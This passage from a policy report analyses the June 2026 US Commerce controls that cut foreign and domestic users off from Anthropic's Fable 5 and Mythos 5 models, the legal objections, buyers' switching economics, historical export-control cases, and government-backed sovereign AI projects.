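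It is also unclear what the controlled item was. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. This would be the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The main objection is that nothing was exported in the ordinary sense. Suppose an engineer in Lisbon asks Fable 5 to find a mistake in a program. The model runs in a data centre in Virginia, and she receives its answer but not the weights or any software she could run. In advisory opinions on cloud computing issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated this kind of remote use as outside its control. The argument would be the same if she were in Boston. The deemed export rule would apply only if she received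 controlled technology or source code, and a user typing questions to a model ordinarily receives neither.

A model's answer could be an export if it contained controlled technical information. That would be a reason to license those answers, which are a tiny share of a model's output, but not others, such as help with a tax form.

The government can reply that the advisory opinions interpret a broad law, and that an agency can change its interpretation. Even the 2009 opinion barred providers from knowingly assisting certain weapons programmes through any service, so remote services were never wholly exempt. A person who can ask a capable model unlimited questions may also get most of the benefit of owning it. But the weapons provision depends on what the provider knows about a particular user, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to people whom nobody suspected of anything.

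BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that it had doubts too. The bill concerns remote access to items already subject to the EAR, so even if it passed, Commerce would still have to show that a model is such an item. The legal position is weaker than that of the November data-centre rule, where BIS can point to the shipment of a physical server. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an unprecedented use of export control law.

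### The lawsuit

One customer took these objections to court. Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the directive, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued in its complaint that Lutnick had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform".

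Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched it off, which is a short time for a model to become integral to a product. Legion may have been describing its plans.

The court never decided the case, because Commerce lifted the controls a week after the filing and Legion dropped the suit. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that every company building on American AI "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". She was speaking for her client, but the legal point is sound. A control that lasts 18 days ends before a court can rule on it, so Commerce can issue another such letter without a judgment against the first.

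### What foreign users lost

Who could use the models depended on the date and, for Mythos 5, on the employer.

| User | 9–12 June | 13–26 June | 27–30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company in Lisbon, Fable 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Software company in Chicago, Fable 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| American power company on Commerce's list, Mythos 5 | If Anthropic had admitted it | No | Yes | Yes |
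| French power company, Mythos 5 | If Anthropic had admitted it | No | No | Subject to talks between Anthropic and Washington |

The Lisbon company lost Fable 5 for 18 full days. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud services waited a little longer to get it back. In the meantime, all of these customers could use Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, or a competitor's, such as GPT-5.5. Most would have lost some quality and some time switching back, but not the service itself. A company that had kept its old system running while it tried the new model would have lost very little.

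The damage could have been much greater if the letter had covered a model that customers had used for a year, because by then they would have adapted their software to it and perhaps dropped the alternatives. It would also have been greater if Commerce had sent similar letters to several developers at once, because customers would have lost the substitutes too.

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic began sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and limited how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that some users thought the model performed worse within days of its return. These are impressions, not measurements. Some of those users may have been getting answers from Opus 4.8, though Anthropic says it tells users when this happens.

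American customers lost the same model for the same number of days as foreign customers, so comparing the two groups would show no particular harm to foreigners. But Anthropic shut out Americans only because it could not tell them apart from other users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for users' nationality. If developers build such checks, Commerce could cut off only foreigners next time, and would face fewer complaints from American businesses.

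### Access lists run by companies

Developers' own access decisions, as well as licensing rules, can keep foreign users out. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations access to models with fewer safeguards so that they can find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers do. Anthropic chooses the partners, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as some organisations outside the United States.

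OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. Sobhan (2026) reports the request in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks. It has since reserved the strongest cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, for a small group of testers.

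OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 restriction two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. No licence requirement was involved, and foreign customers waiting for the model had no decision to appeal. OpenAI may have agreed because it thought the caution sensible, or because the new executive order encouraged such cooperation. It had also recently seen what Commerce could do to a developer whose release the department disliked.

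An allied government that wants such a model for its own cyber defence has no formal way to apply. The Polish agency that protects government networks, for example, would have to persuade Anthropic to give it access. Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic would also have had to obtain an American licence, or Lutnick would have had to add the agency to the annex. The June letter had no exemption for allied governments. Although the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, its British staff lost access under the letter's terms along with everybody else.

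Commerce's approval still seems to matter now that the licence requirement has gone. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic said that it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" to expand access to Glasswing's domestic and international partners, although nothing in the EAR then required it to do so. Allies would therefore probably do best to approach Anthropic and Washington together, which will be easier for governments with close intelligence ties to the United States than for Brazil or Malaysia. A foreign company without government support can approach only the developer.

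These lists can also favour allied defenders in a way that a general release would not. If everybody received Mythos 5 on the same day, a hospital in Kraków would get it at the same time as a criminal gang, which needs to find only one flaw. A period of restricted access lets the owners of important systems find and fix flaws first. Whether the hospital benefits depends on the software it uses. If an American partner finds a flaw in a widely sold operating system, hospitals in Kraków that use it get the fix too, but nobody on the list is likely to examine a patient-records program written in Poland for Polish hospitals.

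### The case for restricting such models, and the reply

Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and that this makes it uniquely attractive to attackers. A government that believes this has good reason to control who can use the model, wherever the weights are.

The ability to cut off access offers only limited protection, because some losses are permanent. An intelligence service that finds a hundred flaws in a week of access still has them after its account is closed, and a competitor that has distilled a model keeps the copy. The 2025 control on weights would have prevented neither, because both require only the model's answers. This also explains why the letter gave so little notice, since a month's warning would have let hostile users keep querying the model for that month.

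Hoefer makes the best case for acting before the evidence is complete. He distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous capability at all. The second approach covers far more models, but he thinks its critics dismiss it too easily, since a capability may have spread by the time a government proves it is new.

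The counterargument is that a control must deny an adversary something to justify the harm it does. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could use a rival American model, or a Chinese one that Lutnick has no power to restrict. Defenders in allied states, who use these tools every day to find weaknesses in their own systems, also lost access to the newest one. A group of cybersecurity experts wrote to the government urging it to reverse the decision. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent. Lutnick's letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Norwegian bank's security team, and a foreign spy can buy or steal an American's account.

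This reply is stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. Commerce has published nothing to contradict Anthropic's claim that the reported bypass did not give access to special abilities, though it might hold classified evidence against it. If a model is more capable than what attackers can get elsewhere, both of Hoefer's approaches lead to some restriction, and the disagreement is over who should be on the list. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it uses a transparent process set by statute.

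Anthropic has also proposed a scoring system for bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The first criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools. A government that adopted this system would be accepting much of Anthropic's side of the dispute, because a bypass that gave attackers only what weaker models already offer would score low on that criterion. Hoefer points out that judging this requires deep and current knowledge of what every other model can do. Agencies may prefer the capability test simply because it is easier to apply.

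Mayer Brown suggests a less drastic option, in which BIS would publish a control in 0Y521, a category of the control list for newly identified items, once it knows which technical features worry it. Developers and foreign customers would then know which models were at risk before any sale. BIS would have to make public at least part of a threshold that the June executive order keeps classified.

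## Why buyers move away from a supplier who may refuse them

A foreign customer of an American AI company must weigh the quality of the product against the chance of losing access to it. The June 2026 shut-off of Fable 5 gave customers reason to think that loss was more likely than before. Buyers of other controlled goods have faced the same choice, and their decisions are better evidence than forecasts from companies that sell chips.

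### The switching condition

Suppose a buyer can use either an American model or a weaker one that nobody can withdraw. The weaker one is the better choice when

p × C > Q

where p is the chance of a cut-off in any one year, C is what a cut-off would cost the buyer, and Q is the yearly value of the American model's better quality, less any extra price. The buyer breaks even when p equals Q ÷ C.

These figures are invented. A hospital network uses an American model to draft letters and summarise patient records, which saves it $4 million a year more than the weaker model would. A cut-off would cost it $10 million in overtime and delays. A national cyber agency uses the same model to search government software for flaws and values the better quality at $10 million a year. Losing the model during an attack would cost the country $200 million. Both think there is a 10% chance of a cut-off each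 year.

| | Hospital network | Cyber agency |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of better quality (Q) | $4 million | $10 million |
| Cost of a cut-off (C) | $10 million | $200 million |
| Break-even chance (Q ÷ C) | 40% | 5% |
| Expected yearly loss at 10% (p × C) | $1 million | $20 million |
| Choice | Stays | Switches |
| Value of a guaranteed licence, per year | $1 million | $10 million |

The agency gains more from the American model than the hospitals do, but it is the one that leaves because losing the model at a bad moment would harm it most.

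After a single shut-off, a buyer knows that p, the yearly chance of a shut-off, is above zero, but not whether it is 2% or 20%. The hospitals would stay with their supplier at any value in that range, but the agency's decision depends on the value, and two sensible officials could disagree. The condition for switching also treats a 10% yearly chance of losing $200 million as equal to a certain loss of $20 million a year, but a minister who would have to resign after the disaster may want to switch at 2%.

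Moving also costs money, which makes buyers slow to leave and slow to come back. If the agency must spend $20 million to move each way and its cost of capital is 10% a year, each move costs the equivalent of $2 million a year. The agency then leaves when p rises above 6% and returns only when p falls below 4%. Between those levels it stays where it is, so a supplier that loses customers during a year of higher risk may not get them back when the risk falls.

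### What a guaranteed licence is worth

A promise of permanent access from Washington would save the hospitals their expected loss of $1 million a year. The same promise would be worth $10 million to the agency, not its full expected loss of $20 million, because the agency can already avoid the risk by giving up $10 million of quality. The value of a guarantee is the smaller of the expected loss (p × C) and the quality the buyer would give up to avoid the risk (Q). The buyer should accept no more than this in costs, such as inspections or matching investment, in return for the promise.

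A promise of continued supply can be worth nothing to a buyer who only partly believes it. If the promise lowers the agency's estimate of the chance of refusal from 10% to 6%, the expected loss from staying is still $12 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of leaving, so the agency leaves. At 4% the expected loss is $8 million, so the agency stays and is $2 million better off than if it had left. A cautious buyer would heavily discount a promise like G42's temporary exemption from chip licences.

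Buyers can also stay with their supplier and keep a backup model. Say the agency pays $3 million a year to keep an open-weight model installed and tested, which reduces the damage from a cut-off to $40 million. Its expected yearly cost is then $3 million plus 10% of $40 million, or $7 million. That is less than the $10 million it would give up by switching, so it keeps the American model. The guarantee is now worth only $7 million to it. American sales would not change, but the agency would be harder to threaten.

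### How one country comes to hold the switch

The condition assumes that someone can cut the buyer off. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a government gains that power. They describe the world economy as networks in which a few hubs have far more connections than other members. Hubs grow because new members tend to join where most others already are, many services become more useful as more people use them, and firms at the centre learn faster. Companies build hubs for efficiency, and the government with authority over a hub can then use it to cut others off without having had to build it.

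Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use its control of a network hub. It can read the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. It also needs domestic institutions that can give the hub orders. In one of their cases, the United States and its allies could both monitor and exclude users of SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. In the other, the internet, the United States could gather information through its technology companies, but it had no agency with the power to make them cut other countries off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more briefly as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

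Advanced chips meet both requirements. Nearly all of them depend on American technology, and BIS has decades of practice in refusing licences. The November 2026 rule also gives BIS information by requiring supplier reports. The legal authority over the models themselves is much less secure. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick tried to get the chokepoint that Washington lacked in the internet case.

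Farrell and Newman point out limits to their theory. Oil comes from so many sellers that nobody controls a single point through which it must pass. A country that is poorly connected to the world economy has less to lose. Governments that expect pressure will also try to leave the network or reshape it. They stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which is the switching condition applied to a whole country. Farrell and Newman cite China's drive for its own chip industry after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. They think American allies matter more than rivals, because allies control other hubs or could credibly build them. In AI, those allies would include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

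Farrell and Newman's theory is hard to prove wrong because it predicts both that buyers will feel locked in and that they will eventually try to escape. Farrell and Newman saw one such attempt by allies begin, and it went badly. After Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, European governments set up a separate payment channel, INSTEX, which handled a single transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Few European companies were willing to risk their American business for Iranian customers.

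### Why each country insulates itself

*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper about Hungary's battery industry, describes a tradeoff in which having several suppliers protects a country from any one of them, but concentration is more efficient. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this tradeoff mathematically in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, starting with financial services such as payment systems.

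Their world has one dominant country, the hegemon, and many others. The hegemon's service gets better as more firms around the world use it, while each country's home version improves only with use at home. Events come in a fixed order:

1. Every government taxes or subsidises its own firms' use of the two services, and cannot change its mind later.
2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm an offer that it can only accept or reject. The firm must pay, or do as the hegemon asks, or lose the service.
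3. Firms accept if complying costs less than losing access. Then everybody produces.

The hegemon can ask for anything up to the amount the firm would lose from exclusion, so it asks for the full amount. This leaves the firm no better off than if it had refused.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows what follows. The figures are the value each country gets from its payment system.

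| Arrangement | Each country gets | The hegemon gets from each |
|---|---|---|
| Hegemon's service, no demands | 10 | 0 |
| Hegemon's service, demands without limit | 4 | 6 |
| Home service only | 6 | 0 |
| Hegemon's service, demands limited to 2 | 8 | 2 |

In the second row, a country gets 4 because its neglected home service would be worth only 4 if the country refused the hegemon's demands. If its firms use only the home service, that service improves to 6, so every government does best by shutting the hegemon out. Each country then gets 6 instead of 4, but 10 was available, and the hegemon gets nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that their basic model ends in complete separation, which leaves every country worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

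When some countries leave, others also become more likely to follow. If half the countries leave, the hegemon's service might be worth only 8 to those that remain. A promise to take no more than 2, which would have kept every country earlier, would then leave them with 6. They could get the same at home, so none would be certain to stay. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

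The last row of the table is the paper's most useful result for licensing policy. A hegemon that commits in advance to taking only a small share does better than one that makes no such commitment, because the others join. This holds even if the rules bind only the hegemon. The paper suggests that the liberal trading order worked this way, and that the US and Chinese governments may now be making more threats because they feel less bound by its rules.

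Little stops the United States from breaking its commitments on export controls, as the short life of the Diffusion Rule suggests. Congress could make them harder to break by opening BIS's decisions to ordinary court challenges, and an agreement with another government would at least add diplomatic consequences for breaking them.

### How much diversification is enough

Complete separation is an extreme result, and in the more general version of the model Clayton and colleagues find only a tendency towards it. They also show that buyers may not need to go far. If the hegemon withholds its part of a group of foreign products, the cost of that group to the buyer is multiplied by

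[1 ÷ (1 − ω)]^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

where ω is the hegemon's share of the foreign supply, and σ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier's product with another's. They use 1.78 for finance, where replacement is hard, and 6 for other goods and services. In finance, a hegemon with 95% of the supply can raise the cost about 47-fold. With 85% it can raise it about 11-fold. For other goods the same two shares give 1.8 and 1.5.

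A country that moves a tenth of its purchases of a hard-to-replace service to other suppliers removes much of the threat of being refused. A supplier that still has 85% of the market may wrongly assume that nothing has changed. Clayton and colleagues warn against the same complacency about the dollar.

The model fits AI imperfectly. It has only one hegemon, whereas a buyer today can turn to China, which may make demands of its own. Governments in the model also foresee exactly what will happen. More importantly, no firm in the model is ever cut off, because every firm accepts the hegemon's offer. Anthropic's foreign customers received no offer in June, so a promise to demand less money or fewer concessions would not have helped a software company in Lisbon. The company would have needed a promise about when access could stop.

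### Satellites after 1999

American satellite makers are the usual example of an industry that lost customers to export controls. In the late 1990s a congressional inquiry found that American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches, and that the advice could improve Chinese missiles. Congress responded by moving commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999. Exports on the munitions list are governed by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

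Under ITAR, one listed American part put an entire foreign satellite under American licensing, so European manufacturers had a reason to replace every such part. The company now called Thales Alenia Space did so and sold an "ITAR-free" satellite, which Chinese operators could launch on cheap Chinese rockets. Apstar 6 was launched in 2005 and Chinasat 6B in 2007. Industry estimates count different things, but they commonly put the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue above 60% in the late 1990s and around 40% in the mid-2000s. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's export control list in 2014.

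Some of that decline would probably have happened anyway. The telecoms crash after 2000 reduced orders, European manufacturers were merging into larger firms with government support, and yearly shares fluctuate in a market with perhaps 20 big orders. The ITAR-free satellite is also weaker evidence than it looks of how allies respond to the risk of refusal, because its best-known customers were Chinese, and their chance of refusal was close to 100%. Operators in Canada or Spain faced delay and paperwork, and it is difficult to tell how many bought European satellites for that reason.

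The "ITAR-free" satellites were also not fully independent of American parts. In 2013 the American electronics company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports of controlled parts that it had wrongly treated as uncontrolled. Some of those parts had gone into the satellites, and Thales Alenia Space stopped offering the satellites.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The controls on encryption left foreigners with a worse product rather than none. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys, while customers at home could have 128 bits. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying the possibilities on borrowed computers.

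In the switching condition, Q was negative for anyone who cared about security, so they had reason to look elsewhere even without any chance of refusal. An Australian programmer, Eric Young, wrote a free encryption library called SSLeay, which others developed into OpenSSL, now a standard part of the internet. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United States loosened its limits on encryption exports in stages and dropped most of them in January 2000.

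Foreign encryption products would have appeared without the US export controls, since the internet was growing fast and the mathematics was public. The survey counted products, not sales, and many of the 805 were no stronger than what American firms could export. The episode does show that buyers can replace one restricted component and keep the rest of a product. Most Europeans went on using American browsers, while firms such as Germany's Brokat sold banks software that wrapped strong encryption around the weak export version.

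### Country tiers for supercomputers

In 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for high-performance computers, much as the Diffusion Rule later did for AI chips. Close allies needed no licence. Poland and South Korea were in the second tier and needed one for machines above 10,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Israel, India and China were in the third, where the limit was 7,000 for civilian users and 2,000 for military ones. Countries under embargo were in the fourth.

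Ordinary computers improved so quickly that the export limits soon covered machines nobody thought dangerous. By 2002 the third-tier limit had risen to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the original civilian figure. Buyers did not visibly move away from American suppliers, which still built the great majority of the machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers in the mid-2000s.

That is probably because the limits rarely affected buyers, though it could also mean that buyers tolerate tiers. Washington kept raising the limits, and customers could link ordinary computers together. Buyers also lacked good alternatives, because Japan, the other main manufacturer, had agreed to apply similar safeguards. India did react to an earlier and firmer refusal. After the United States refused in the 1980s to sell it the most powerful Cray machine it wanted, India founded a computing centre in 1988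 and in 1991 presented its own supercomputer, PARAM 8000, which ran on British processors.

The tiers are relevant to the argument over the 2025 quotas because a limit that rises as technology improves may cause little harm, but the Diffusion Rule's country quota was fixed.

### What happened to American suppliers

These cases have no good comparison group, so nobody can say what buyers would have done without the controls. *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, comes closer to having one. It identifies the American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS put on its restricted lists, and compares each supplier with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China, but not to the listed companies. The comparison runs from three years before each listing to three years after.

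Affected suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the law intended. They also dropped other Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than the comparison firms did, and signed up 60% to 68% fewer new ones. The researchers found no evidence that suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or allied countries over the three years. Revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, while investment hardly changed. Within 20 days of a listing, the average supplier's shares fell 2.5% more than market movements would predict, a loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion across all 156.

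The listed Chinese companies recovered better. They found new Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign firms that already sold to them earned more, especially firms in countries allied with the United States.

The trade war of 2018 and 2019 could also explain the results. Crosignani and colleagues argue that tariffs hit exporters to China in general, so they also affected the comparison firms. They dismiss the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories, because it came at the end of their data. Share prices can fall because investors expect Chinese retaliation or further listings, so the $130 billion is partly a forecast. The data on supplier relationships come from public disclosures, and companies have good reason to stop disclosing sales to a notorious customer. For the results on revenue and jobs, the researchers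 also left out 17 suppliers whose first listing was not the one that hurt their shares most. This makes a finding of damage more likely, although they report similar but noisier results with the 17 included.

The study offers little direct evidence about allies because it focused on Chinese firms that BIS had singled out. Its most relevant finding is that some Chinese customers who were never on a list also lost their suppliers. For a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil, the risk of losing supply includes the chance that a nervous supplier stops selling, which may be larger than the chance that BIS refuses a licence.

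### Replacing a model and replacing a satellite part

Engineers spend years testing a substitute for a satellite part, because it must work for 15 years where nobody can repair it. A company can switch to a different AI model within days, as Anthropic's customers did in June when they went back to Opus 4.8. It will probably have to rewrite its instructions and check the answers again, and a hospital may need fresh approval from its regulator. But the cost of a cut-off, C, is low for most users as long as another supplier is still selling.

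A customer that moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still depends on a supplier under the US government. The move protects it from a government letter to Anthropic alone, but not from a rule covering all US suppliers. Only non-US models, or open-weight models already running on the customer's own machines, reduce that risk. The non-US options include Chinese models, whatever other risks they bring.

Frontier models are harder to replace than satellite parts, partly because buyers can lose access to them suddenly. A satellite component stays in orbit after the US government changes its policy, while access to a model over the internet can be cut off in the middle of a working day. A service is therefore riskier to depend on than a delivered product of the same quality, which gives buyers a reason to prefer weights and chips they hold themselves.

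The second difference is how quickly the products improve. Thales Alenia Space had a fairly stable standard to meet, because a satellite part that was good enough in 1999 was usually good enough in 2005. A rival AI model that catches up this year may be well behind next year. The quality advantage Q therefore keeps returning, and buyers who dislike the risk of refusal may keep accepting it. Q is largest for the most capable cyber models, which Commerce is also most likely to restrict, so the cyber agency in the example faces both a larger quality advantage and a higher risk of refusal.

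Chips are the hardest part to replace. A European satellite maker could find European components, or at least believed it could, but a buyer of advanced AI chips will find almost none outside the reach of the foreign direct product rule. In the formula above, models probably behave more like ordinary goods, with several usable substitutes, and chips more like finance. Nobody has estimated σ for either. If this guess is right, a country can protect its daily use of AI fairly cheaply by keeping a good open-weight model on machines it already owns, but protecting its ability to train new models would cost far more.

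## What dependent countries build for themselves

Governments were paying for their own AI data centres, models and datasets well before Washington cut off Fable 5. These projects are usually described as sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to run, adapt or train AI systems without another government's consent. Few of them achieve that, and most depend on American chips, companies or models at some point.

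### Counting the projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a public list of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets out the rules for inclusion. A government must state a national purpose for the project and back it with both a document, such as a contract or law, and something of value, such as money, land or computing time. The minimum contribution is $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or dataset, and CNAS uses its own judgement where a budget is secret. Subscriptions to a foreign company's ordinary AI service do not count.

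The list had 184 projects in 67 countries by June 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classifies 59% of them as infrastructure, 32% as models and 9% as data. Ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Few other countries have disclosed totals above a few hundred million dollars. These sums mix announced, contracted and spent money, so they reflect what countries hope to build better than what they have built.

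According to CNAS, 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. The estimate is based on where large clusters are located, so chips that an American company runs in Abu Dhabi count as Emirati. Companies from the two countries also make virtually all the top-ranked models on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, not whether a lower-ranked model would be good enough for a tax office.

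More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Between the April and August editions, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37%. The increase could mean countries are becoming more independent, or only that the newest projects have not named their partners yet.

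### Who runs the data centres

A foreign government can have the power to give orders to the company that runs a data centre in another country. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how common this is. They collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. They searched country by country with an AI search tool, reviewed every entry by hand and ended data collection in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects publish the number of chips they use, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power.

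| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share of value is 48% if none of the unknown operators is American and 84% if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. The search may have favoured American companies, because the standard question asked about partnerships with large companies. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, and calculate that American legal authority could reach 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of the world total.

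A hospital in Nairobi might use a local data centre run by an American company. The data centre would be subject to Kenyan law because of its location and to American law because of its operator. If Washington ordered the company to stop serving the hospital and a Kenyan court ordered it to continue, the company would have to break one country's law. Richardson and colleagues call the operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", and they warn that a legal claim gives a government control only if it can enforce the claim. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court to fight any order to suspend its services. A lawsuit would help less if the company had to obey while it waited for a ruling, and the June control on Fable 5 ended before any court could rule.

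The November 2026 licensing rule makes chips easier to get for American-owned operators in Malaysia and Brazil than for local ones, so Americans will probably own more of both countries' computing power. Local firms could still rent that power and build products on it, but fewer local engineers would learn to run large clusters.

Malaysia's delays began before the rule, though. Richardson and colleagues found reports of setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, for 30% of the Malaysian projects in their sample, compared with 12% overall. Malaysian buyers did not yet need a licence when data collection ended, so the rule cannot explain all of the delays there now.

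### Running a model at home

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey call the ability to run finished models on domestic machines "inference sovereignty". In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), they give an order-of-magnitude estimate that a country could equip itself for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

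Even an open-weight model needs substantial hardware. Kimi K3, which China's Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (learned weights). Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, one group of 64 would cost $3.2 million and ten groups would cost $32 million. If the chips were H100s, each group would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1 million.

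A Polish ministry can buy those 64 chips without a US licence, while a Brazilian ministry needs one. Brazil would probably get the licence for a small government order, but it would still need US approval to buy hardware meant to protect it from US decisions.

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep one open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend regularly testing the switch to the fallback and storing its weights locally, because a government can close a download site as easily as an online service.

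### Adapting and training models

Governments can also adapt an existing model to their own languages and institutions. The cheap way to do this is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs single-digit millions of dollars per model. Of the 25 projects whose starting model CNAS could identify, 14 used Llama, the open-weight family from the American company Meta. A country keeps the version it has downloaded whatever Meta or the US government does later, but it has no guarantee of access to the next one.

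Three programmes in smaller or non-aligned ecosystems show the range:

- **SEA-LION** is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a government-funded programme. Singapore announced S$70 million for national work on language models in December 2023. The first SEA-LION models were small and trained from scratch, while later ones start from foreign open-weight models.
- **Sarvam** is an Indian company that trains models on Indian languages with government support, for uses that include health and education. India presented its models at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. India has 11 projects on the CNAS list, more than any other country.
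- **Latam-GPT** is a model for Latin America that Chile's president, Gabriel Boric, announced in February 2026. RUSI links it to what it calls the region's first supercomputing centre.

All three address a problem that export licences did not cause: large developers pay little attention to languages with few wealthy customers. A Chilean model is equally useful to someone translating into Mapudungun whether or not Fable 5 is available.

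Some countries train models from scratch because they worry about being cut off, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). There were 21 such projects in June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's size, but they can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, and it now translates the canton's confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout does. The comparison favours Apertus because Scout had not been fine-tuned for the task, but the canton only needed a translator it could run itself.

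The South Korean model A.X K1 is one of the larger attempts. A consortium under the telecoms company SK Telecom trained its 519 billion parameters for about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s. Even if every chip had run at its full speed on 8-bit numbers throughout, the total would be

1,536 × 73 × 86,400 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the 2025 control on model weights. The chips total about 24 million TPP, which is also within the Diffusion Rule's yearly exemption for small orders. Under that rule, a company in Brazil could have bought enough chips for a model like A.X K1 without a licence and without using any of Brazil's quota. Under the November 2026 rule it needs a licence, so for a project of this size Brazil is now worse off than under the Diffusion Rule.

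### The European package and the British model

On 3 June, the European Commission announced two legislative proposals, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in energy (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). The Chips Act 2.0 deals with semiconductors, and the Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to expand Europe's cloud and data centre capacity. The aim is to triple data centre capacity, according to CEWSE (2026) at the Warsaw School of Economics. The Act would add to two existing schemes, AI factories and the much larger gigafactories (IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, *Proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, 2026).

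Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) reports that data centres would get the largest sum, €200 billion by 2036. Semiconductors would get €120 billion, and €100 billion would go to gigafactories, AI and cloud services. The open-source strategy would get €2 billion over seven years. Open Future describes most of these sums as mobilisation targets, meaning the Commission hopes private investors will provide much of the money.

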